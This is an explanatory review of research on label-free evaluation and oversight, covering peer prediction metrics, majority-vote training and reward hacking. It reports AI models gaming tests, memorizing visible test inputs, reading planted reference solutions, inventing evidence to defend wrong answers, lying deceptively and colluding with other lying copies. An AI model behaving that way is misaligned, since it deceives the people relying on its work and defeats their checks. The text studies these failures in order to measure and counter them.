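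They measured the gap between the average scores of good-faith and problematic reports, in standard deviations. TVD-MI, GPPM and a metric similar to GEM all separated the two groups by more than 0.5 on every dataset. Averaged over the ten datasets, the gap was 5.3 for TVD-MI, 2.4 for GPPM and 2.0 for the GEM-like metric. (The paper's text gives 5.2, 2.7 and 1.9, which don't match its results for the individual datasets.)

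The same GPT-4o mini did much worse when judging which of two reports was better without seeing the source. Its average gap was 0.3, and on three datasets it preferred the problematic reports. Its worst gap was −1.69, on peer reviews. Reviews that misdescribed a paper's method scored 0.91, as high as faithful reviews, while reviews by the conference's actual reviewers scored 0.38.

A judge without access to the paper can't detect when a review misdescribes it. When the judge had access to the source, its average gap rose to 3.5, higher than for GPPM or the GEM-like metric, and it beat TVD-MI on two datasets, but its gap on peer reviews was still only 0.26. The TVD-MI critic didn't have access to the source, but it had a second report on the same source for comparison, which makes misdescriptions easier to detect.

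TVD-MI barely distinguished faithful AI-written peer reviews from bad ones. It gave the faithful reviews an average score of 0.90, and gave both low-effort reviews and reviews with falsified results 0.89. Human reviews scored only 0.82. An AI reviewer would have scored almost as well by skimming the paper, and a human reviewer might have scored higher by writing like the AI. Most of the reviews in the comparison came from one model, so a human review may share less with them even if it is better.

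A single comparison is also much less reliable than the large gaps suggest. Robertson and Koyejo calculated how often a pair of faithful reports on the same source scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic report. Chance would be 50%. With TVD-MI, the faithful pair scored higher 70% to 77% of the time on the translation and summarization datasets, and 54% of the time on peer reviews. The gaps are larger because they compare averages over many reports, which cancels most of the noise that an evaluator with only two reports is left with.

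### Attacks that change only the surface

The researchers then changed summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: altering the case of letters at regular intervals, replacing formatting with short coded tags, adding a fixed string of X's, or inserting short coded markers throughout the text. None of these changes makes a summary more useful. In the table below, the second and third columns show how TVD-MI's average score and its gap between good-faith and problematic reports changed. The remaining columns show how often each metric ranked a pair of faithful reports above a mixed pair.

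| Attack | TVD-MI score | TVD-MI gap | TVD-MI | GPPM | GEM-like | Judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 77.2% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| Altered case | +0.07 | −2.3 | 70.7% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| Coded tags | +0.08 | −1.3 | 74.5% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| Padding | +0.03 | −0.4 | 75.9% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Coded markers | +0.11 | −1.9 | 71.4% | 60.6% | 55.2% | 53.6% |

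TVD-MI remained the most accurate under every attack. The judge without the source was at or below chance, with figures between 46% and 51%.

But all four attacks raised TVD-MI's scores. On this dataset, a writer would have gained slightly by disfiguring the text, which violates even the no-gain condition. Altering the case and padding with X's depend only on the report, so they can't have increased the true information. The critic had probably missed some of what the original summaries shared. Robertson and Koyejo derived the coded tags and markers from the context, however. If two summaries of the same post received the same code, the code itself identified them as a pair, and the data-processing inequality doesn't apply.

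The attacks also reduced TVD-MI's gap, initially 7.2, by an average of 1.5. A gap can shrink because problematic reports gain more than good ones or because the scores become noisier. Robertson and Koyejo argue that the results fit their theorem because the gap for the GEM-like metric, which uses Shannon information, shrank more, by 2.1. But GPPM also uses logarithms, and its gap shrank by only 0.2, so the prediction holds for one of the two logarithmic metrics.

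### Splitting a report into statements

Xu and colleagues' 2026 study tests more broadly, using three sets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. It also introduces a version of TVD-MI that works on individual claims. A model splits the reference report into claims, and the critic decides whether the candidate report supports each one. The score is the share of those claims the candidate supports, minus the share it supports from reference reports for unrelated tasks. If Ann's review supports six of the ten claims in Ben's review of the same paper, and one in ten claims from reviews of other papers, her review scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

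The change addresses the main weakness of the full-report version, which often fails to penalize a degraded report. A review missing half its sentences is still recognizably about the same paper, so the answer to the "same source?" question doesn't change. Reversing the verdicts of conference reviews hardly changed the full-report score, and cutting medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised it by 0.34 standard deviations. With separate statements, each missing claim can lower the score.

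The table compares the metrics with language models that judged each report directly against the reference. The first column is the average rank correlation with human ratings on the four datasets that have them. A correlation of 1 means an identical ranking.

| Metric | Agreement with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.30 | 7 | 5 |
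| TVD-MI, full report | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| TVD-MI, statements | 0.28 | 0 | 3 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 20 | 5 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 18 | 4 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 19 | 5 |
| Judge: GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 26 | 10 |

The manipulations included rephrasing, adding filler, and making opinions more favourable, more hostile, more cautious or more extreme. When Xu and colleagues made reviews more favourable, GPT-4o mini raised their scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. GEM raised them much less. Rephrasing conference reviews raised GEM's score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

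Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the critic in both versions of TVD-MI. The same model could be manipulated in 20 tests when it judged quality and in none when it compared content, which suggests that what the model is asked matters more than which model is used. The estimation method also matters. Xu and colleagues tried twelve designs that aim to measure mutual information, and their correlations with human ratings on individual datasets ranged from −0.40 to 0.48.

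A metric passed a manipulation test if its average score did not rise significantly, which is easy for a noisy metric. A metric that produced random numbers would fail only one or two of the 30 manipulation tests, but it would miss about 35 of the 37 degradations. So the full-report version passing every manipulation test is weak evidence by itself. The statement-level version's record is more convincing because it also detected 34 of the degradations.

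All three degradations it missed were "surface reports", which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited material such as the opening of a news article. The judges often preferred these to the originals. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 1.18 standard deviations higher. Xu and colleagues count this preference as a failure. But an answer that a capable model writes from the question alone isn't necessarily worse than the original, so the judges may sometimes have been right.

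### Agreement with people or resistance to gaming

The judges agreed with human ratings considerably better than any of the information-based metrics. This is probably partly because people also value qualities other than shared information, such as clarity and organization. A student who rewrites a muddled review so that the author can follow it has improved it, even without adding facts. Some of the increases that Xu and colleagues count as successful manipulation may therefore reflect better writing.

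Judges may also agree with people partly because both have the same weaknesses. The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues cites an experiment in which people rated reviews more highly when meaningless text was added. A metric that matched human ratings perfectly would also give the padded reviews higher scores.

The better choice depends on whether writers can respond to the metric. A judge is more accurate for ranking existing reports whose writers had no reason to tailor them to a language model. The judge's score correlates with quality in ordinary reports, but, as with Laidlaw and colleagues' proxies, that correlation can break down once someone optimizes for the score, which may happen if it determines writers' pay or a model's training. The statement-level metric is a less accurate guide to what people value, but the tested forms of embellishment don't raise its score.

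The metric's protection also depends on the reference. Five of the seven datasets in the 2026 study came with trusted reference answers, and only the candidate reports were manipulated. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a group of writers all take the same shortcut. In 2024, Xu and colleagues warned that if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's reviews, a metric of this kind could give GPT-4o the highest score. An evaluator therefore needs at least some references that contain independent human judgment.

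### An adversary that searches for weaknesses

Both experimental studies used a fixed list of changes, chosen in advance. Such a test shows whether a particular change raises the score on average, but not what would happen if a writer tried many changes and kept the one that scored highest.

Suppose rewording a review without changing its content moves its score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average reworded review gains nothing, so the metric passes the test. But a writer who scores 100 versions and submits the best gains about 0.25. A writer without access to the other reviews could generate substitutes with a language model and score the versions against those.

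GEM's resistance to manipulation has depended on the test. In 2024, rephrasing conference reviews did not significantly raise its score. The 2026 study used a stronger prompt that also allowed the model to reorganize the review, and the score rose. Xu and colleagues think the new structure made it easier to match the review with the reference.

The obvious way to try to game TVD-MI is to increase overlap. In their peer-review experiment, Robertson and Koyejo prompted the critic to look for shared details, facts and names, so a writer could fill a review with such details whether or not they helped anyone. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this attack.

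Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Training a model on the score, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes for peer prediction, amounts to such a search with very many attempts.

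## Does peer prediction still work when models are trained on it?

Training a model on a peer prediction score makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. The model therefore doesn't have to work out which answers score best, as a person paid by peer prediction would. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) points out that the usual proofs of honest equilibria assume agents who update their beliefs by the laws of probability. A model in training may not do that, and the proofs don't show that training will find the honest equilibrium.

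### Source, target and expert

Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen tried peer prediction as a training reward in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question independently. They take turns as the source, which is scored, and the target, whose answer is used to score it. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer with and without the source's answer in its prompt. As with GEM, the source's reward is the amount by which its answer raises the log-probability of the target's answer, but the expert can be much smaller than the participants. The expert's prompt also includes three earlier questions with answers, so that it can learn how the target usually responds. In the theory, the expert receives a logarithmic score for its own predictions, but Qiu and colleagues did not train it in their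 experiments.

In one example, Eve, Ruth and Grace explain when a legal rule of evidence does not apply, and Eve deceptively invents an exception for mind-reading specialists. The expert gives another participant's answer a log-probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve scores −16.4. Over all pairings, Ruth totals 34.9, Grace 33.8 and Eve −16.7. Qiu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and train a model on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to give the higher-scoring answer and less likely to give the other.

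These totals include a score for how well each answer predicts itself. With an accurate expert, that score would be higher for more surprising answers. The proofs leave it out, and without it the totals are 19.0, 9.5 and −21.4, which are in the same order.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Answering and predicting honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, so other equilibria can tie with the honest one, for example when everyone swaps labels in the same way.

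Honesty here means reporting what the model believes, so the theorem doesn't protect against shared mistakes. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, but the obvious answer is three, and the person who set this question for the SAT in 1982 got it wrong. Suppose the target answers three, and the expert initially gives that answer a probability of 60%. A source that also answers three raises the probability to 90% and scores 0.41. A source that correctly answers four lowers it to 40% and scores −0.41, though it could recover some of this loss by mentioning that many people answer three.

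The second theorem drops the shared prior. It draws each participant's and each expert's prior independently from one distribution, and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if both groups are large enough. Let ε be the most that anyone can gain by deviating, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| the number of possible answers. *K* limits how strongly one answer can be evidence for another and how far priors can disagree. Each group then needs at least

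16 × (*K*/ε) × log(*K*/ε + |A|/δ)

members. For a question with four options, *K* is roughly 9 if nobody ever gives an option a probability below 1%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 7,400 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about seven million of each, even if *K* stays at 9. The experiments used at most 16 participants and six experts, so their results have to stand without this guarantee.

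### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with 120,000 preference pairs. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size.

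The original model answered 50.8% of questions correctly. The table shows how far the repair brought back its accuracy.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | After 400 steps of repair | After 3,200 | After 6,400 | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 38.4% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 34.4% | 43.1% | 43.2% | 54% |

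The paper's claim that the training recovered most of the drop is therefore slightly overstated. The comparison with LLM judges is more impressive. Training with peer prediction and the 135-million-parameter expert recovered more accuracy than training on preference pairs chosen by the same small model used as a judge, or by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The experiment put little optimization pressure on the score, though Qiu and colleagues conclude that the score withstands it. They scored the answers once, before the repair training began, so the model never got to try new answers and discover which ones the score overrates. Three of the four participants were also honest, so the experiment shows that the score can pick truthful answers out of a mostly truthful set. The same training hardly affected an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to restore lost truthfulness more than it adds any.

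The score also predicts accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where training on the score might push a model away from correct answers.

### Why did weaker experts catch more lies?

The paper's most surprising finding is that small experts detected deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues scored honest and deceptive copies of the same model and measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of an LLM judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger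 than the expert.

Their explanation is that a strong expert can mostly work out the target's answer itself, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a lie misleads it more.

That explanation must be incomplete, because the scoring formula is symmetric. By the rules of probability, A's answer raises the log-probability of B's by exactly as much as B's raises A's. An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give two participants the same score for predicting each other, even if one of them was lying. In the example, errors in the expert's probabilities must explain why Ruth and Grace earned 4.2 and 8.2 for predicting Eve's answer, while Eve earned −16.4 and −5.0 for predicting theirs.

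The method may therefore work partly because a weak expert believes lies. An expert trained to predict well could learn how a particular model lies and infer the truth from its answers. A consistent liar could then score as well as an honest model, just like a grader who reverses every mark. Qiu and colleagues leave joint training of all three roles to future work.

Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie.

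### When half the group lies

The paper's guarantees against deviation cover only a participant who deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees don't extend to collusion. In an appendix, they vary the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. A lone liar scores badly, but two or three liars score well. The liars didn't need to coordinate, because a shared instruction made their answers similar enough to predict one another. A shared habit learned in training could have the same effect, as when graders all judge an essay by its length.

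Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, and adding human participants. In their slides, they call the first suggestion a heuristic, not a robust solution. Diversity may also be hard to maintain, since training several models on the same reward could make them more alike.

Diversity also wouldn't help with information that only one participant has. If no other answer depends on it, reporting it earns nothing.

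Models can learn to collude without planning to deceive. *PROVE* (2026) studies AI agents that check each other's work over long tasks. Accepting a peer's work without evidence earns the highest reward whenever the peer is right more than half the time, so agents that learn from the feedback gradually come to do it. A penalty for harmful outcomes changes this only if its weight is large enough, which in the paper's environment means above about 11. The required weight grows without limit as peers become more reliable, so careless approval is hardest to deter among agents that rarely make mistakes.

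### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

A simpler way to reward a model without labels is to have it answer each question many times and give a point to each answer that matches the most common one. This directly rewards confident errors. If most of the answers to the circle puzzle are three, an answer of three gets a point and an answer of four gets nothing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

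The penalty for disagreeing with the majority increases as agreement grows. Many developers use GRPO, a training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 9 of 16 answers agree, each of them gets +0.88 and each of the others gets −1.13. If 15 agree, each of them gets only +0.26 and the other gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that this suppresses exploration and drives the model towards a single answer.

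*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose much faster when the model was trained on competition mathematics with majority voting than with true labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that long training on rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking and performance collapse. For example, *JURY-RL* points out that a model can maximize agreement by putting the same common symbol in every answer box. Peer prediction would give no reward for this, as long as the expert had learned to expect the symbol.

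Yet training on majority votes often works well, even though many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training on many questions at once. Each training step sums the updates from all the questions in a batch, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Updates from wrong votes mostly cancel when their directions are unrelated, while updates from correct votes reinforce each other. Once a batch is large, quadrupling the number of questions roughly quadruples the useful signal but only doubles the combined size of unrelated errors.

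In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole update was estimated to make the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately flipped some true labels. Flipping 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping 30% by a rule based on answer length destroyed it.

The harm from wrong votes therefore depends mainly on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, and on questions that a model revisits until its errors build up. They measured how much the errors had in common only at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, so their result doesn't rule out a collapse later in training. Training on true labels still gave better final results than training on majority votes.

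Some methods give the vote less weight when the majority is small. This helps with uncertain answers, but *PaceReasoner* (2026), which uses such a weighting, acknowledges that a confidently wrong consensus can still reinforce errors.

### Training on the group's final answer

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treat the last answer as the group's conclusion. For each earlier answer, they calculate *r*, how much it raises the log-probability of the conclusion. The model that gave the answer then trains on it with weight 1/(1 + e^(*r*/3)). An answer with *r* = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with *r* = −3 gets 0.73.

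This is an odd way to use the score. Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections, but training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, so the answers that point away from the group's conclusion get the strongest reinforcement. Something else must move the models towards the conclusion, probably the last model's training on the final answer at full weight. Each model can be last because the order changes between rounds.

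The method does not penalize a confident shared error. If the models all agree on a wrong answer, the last one learns it at full weight and the others at a reduced weight.

The method nevertheless raised the accuracy of three small models by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics datasets. Training on majority-vote answers raised it by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the weights caused the improvement. The models also trained on the test questions, though without seeing the correct answers.

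Training lasted five rounds. Gains mostly slowed in the later rounds, and a few models fell slightly from their peak, but none collapsed. The paper's convergence theorem is little help in predicting the effects of longer training, because its equations assume that the group's judgment can only improve. They imply that every model eventually reaches perfect accuracy if at least one starts above zero. After five rounds, the best model on one of the datasets was still improving but had reached only about 26% accuracy.

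### Labels that predict each other

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues use a method called internal coherence maximization to search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning that a pretrained model can infer each label from all the others. They used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

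Unlike peer prediction, mutual predictability doesn't subtract what the model would have guessed anyway, so labeling every claim "true" would make each label easy to predict from the rest. The consistency requirement rules out some bad labelings, such as those that accept two contradictory answers, but a set of mistakes can be both consistent and mutually predictable. For example, labels that followed popular belief might score as well as labels that followed the truth.

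The search relies on the pretrained model, so the assistant can't make the labels easier to predict during training, unlike a model rewarded for matching its own majority vote. It will still learn any errors in the labels. The comparison of finished assistants doesn't show whether those errors would grow over repeated rounds of labelling and training.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are. They built harder datasets, in which some other feature stands out more than truth, one label is much more common than the other, or some questions have no clear answer. No technique they tried performed reliably on any of them. Combining several models, or adding training on easier questions with known answers, only partly recovered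 the lost performance.

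## Which oversight schemes leave gaming cheap?

Suppose an agent's score is *w* + 2*g*, where *w* is the effort it puts into real work and *g* is the effort it puts into gaming. Quality equals *w*. If the agent has one unit of effort to divide between the two, moving effort from work to gaming raises the score and lowers quality by the same amount. An honest agent, which puts all its effort into work, would score 1. The highest possible score is 2, which the agent gets by putting all its effort into gaming, and quality then falls to zero.

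Now suppose that gaming draws on a separate resource, so the agent can put a full unit into work and another into gaming. Gaming then raises its score from 1 to 3, while quality stays at 1.

The agent gains points by gaming in both cases. The work lost in the first case harms the evaluator, so it doesn't deter the agent.

A penalty might deter gaming. Suppose the evaluator catches gaming with probability *q*, cancels the 2 points it earned and deducts another 3. Gaming then earns an average of 2 − 5*q* points per unit of effort. If gaming displaces work, which earns 1 point per unit, the agent does better to work once *q* exceeds 20%. If gaming displaces nothing, it is still worthwhile until *q* reaches 40%. Deterring gaming therefore requires a higher chance of detection when the gaming doesn't reduce quality.

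In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the classic model of an employee with several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. If attending to one duty makes it harder to attend to the others, a strong reward for the measurable duty draws effort away from the rest. A fixed wage can then be better than a bonus, if the employee will do some work without a bonus. A fixed reward can't train an AI system, because this kind of training relies on differences in reward.

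The return on work also depends on how hard the task is. Gaming that earns 2 points per unit of effort wouldn't be worthwhile on an easy task where work earns 3, but it would be on a hard task where work might earn only 0.2. The model therefore predicts more gaming on harder tasks. An AI system can learn to game without calculating these returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training pushes models towards an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less effort there. If honest attempts at a problem succeed 5% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, and a model tries both equally often, training will reinforce the shortcut 18 times as often.

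Most AI systems work under one or more of the following kinds of oversight.

| Scheme | What the evaluator sees | What can change without better work | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The output, often for only a few minutes | Tone, confidence, invented evidence | Errors that the reader notices |
| Learned reward model or AI judge | The text of the output | Length, favoured words, other features that the model overrates | Faults that the model recognizes |
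| Automatic tests of code | Results on chosen inputs | Behaviour on other inputs, and how the agent got the answer | A wrong result on a chosen input |

### Human approval

In the usual form of training on human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model for answers the second rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training improves the answers. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

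For the questions, the reward came from models that imitated human judgments. For the programs, it came from the two easiest test cases for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
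|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics or a more consistent argument. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

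Participants also reported how confident they were, but those answers are less informative. In the programming task, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Anyone who thought their verdict was more likely right than wrong could therefore expect to earn the most by claiming full confidence. This doesn't affect the approval figures, which depend only on which side of 50% a person chose.

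A model's approval score does not fall when the model becomes more persuasive. An error lowers the score only if the reader finds it, and here the training made errors harder to find.

### Reward models and AI judges

A learned reward model gives an answer a numerical score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system optimizes that score harder. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it.

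They then optimized against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-*n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. As in Wahi's calculated example, the proxy score kept rising while the true measure, here the gold score, peaked and then fell. The researchers call this pattern overoptimization. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

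where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or a choice among about 147 answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

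Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score two points above the mean on the proxy will then be, on average, one point above the mean on the gold score. Half of the proxy gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a proxy that badly overrates some unusual answers.

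Developers can also train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Errors in a reward model can also be harmless but persistent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, which reinforced the habit.

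An AI judge, which compares or grades answers on request, has the same weakness even when the system it judges gets no further training. Wahi reports that a revised prompt led one system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary in its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. AI judges of written reviews also gave higher scores after favourable rewording that added no content.

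### Automatic tests of code

Tone and length don't affect a test score, but tests check only selected results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code or changed a task's set-up instead of solving the task. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they seem to have known that users didn't want this.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checked a query that did both.

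Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size was only a rough predictor of the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the visible test inputs.

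Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, but that name is too strong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. An agent can build every feature in good faith and still fail to make them work together. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates quality, but it includes both gaming and unfinished work.

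*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes that ambiguity by making the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. It found that stronger models generally cheat more, whereas stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench. The two results are compatible because greater ability makes it easier both to do the task and to game the tests, and only gaming can earn points when the task is impossible.

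Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured gaming on 89 ordinary tasks that agents could solve honestly. For each task, they put a folder containing the reference solution and tests in the agent's workspace and recorded whether the agent opened the files. The table shows the share of runs in which it did.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
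|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably includes some agents that saw nothing wrong in reading the files. A note in the folder explained the files' purpose but didn't forbid opening them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The second column is more informative, because an evaluator can usually give a general warning but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. For four of the five models, the warning cut the rate roughly in half. Gemini's rate rose, but that could be chance, because each condition had fewer than 90 runs. All these rates are minimums, because the monitoring covered only the planted files.

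Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as the effort model predicts. But rates differ so much between set-ups that no single number describes a model. Roth and colleagues gave four of these models the contradictory tests from *ImpossibleBench*, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of them. The same models cheated on at most 2% of another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on the contradictory tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same inconsistency across 21 text games.

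How often agents game a metric also depends on the type of task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks but only 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program.

### Where real performance fell

The score rose or stayed high in all of these cases, but real performance fell in only some. Whether it falls depends largely on whether gaming replaces the work.

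| Case | Real performance | Does gaming displace the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Long optimization against a reward model | Rose, then fell | Yes, an overrated answer replaces a better one |
| Training on human approval | Correctness barely changed | Mostly not, the same answer gets a better defence |
| Adopting an AI judge's vocabulary | Precision unchanged | No, only the wording changes |
| Memorizing the visible tests | A program that fails on other inputs | Yes, the real program is missing |
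| Copying a reference solution | The output may be correct | Yes, but the copy is as good as the work |

Whether gaming appears to reduce task performance depends on how performance is measured. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, so a wrong program could fail more tests without changing the share counted as correct. In one example, both models wrote wrong programs, but the original model's passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%.

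When an agent copies a program, the program may work perfectly, but its score no longer indicates whether the agent could have written it. This matters once the agent gets a job with no existing solution to copy.

The gap between the visible and hidden scores doesn't show whether performance fell. Zhao and colleagues found that in several settings this gap widened as agents kept revising their programs. The hidden score may have stayed the same if the visible score was still rising, but it must have dropped if the visible score had already reached its maximum. Wahi therefore recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap.

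### Do the usual repairs make gaming cost more?

Keeping a model close to a reference policy limits how far it can optimize, but it restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. The KL divergence penalty that Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy. It only stopped the optimization earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also could not find one safe distance for all methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-*n* did for the same amount of optimization.

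The useful distance also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simple model of the problem that the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of human comparisons and *p* is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Once *K* reaches the logarithm, increasing *K* further can't raise the limit on the gain. With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, that point is 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would move it to 9.9 nats and raise the limit by only 14%.

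Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, fit this pattern well. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. The researchers used the gold model to locate each peak, whereas a developer has to estimate it from a limited number of trusted checks.

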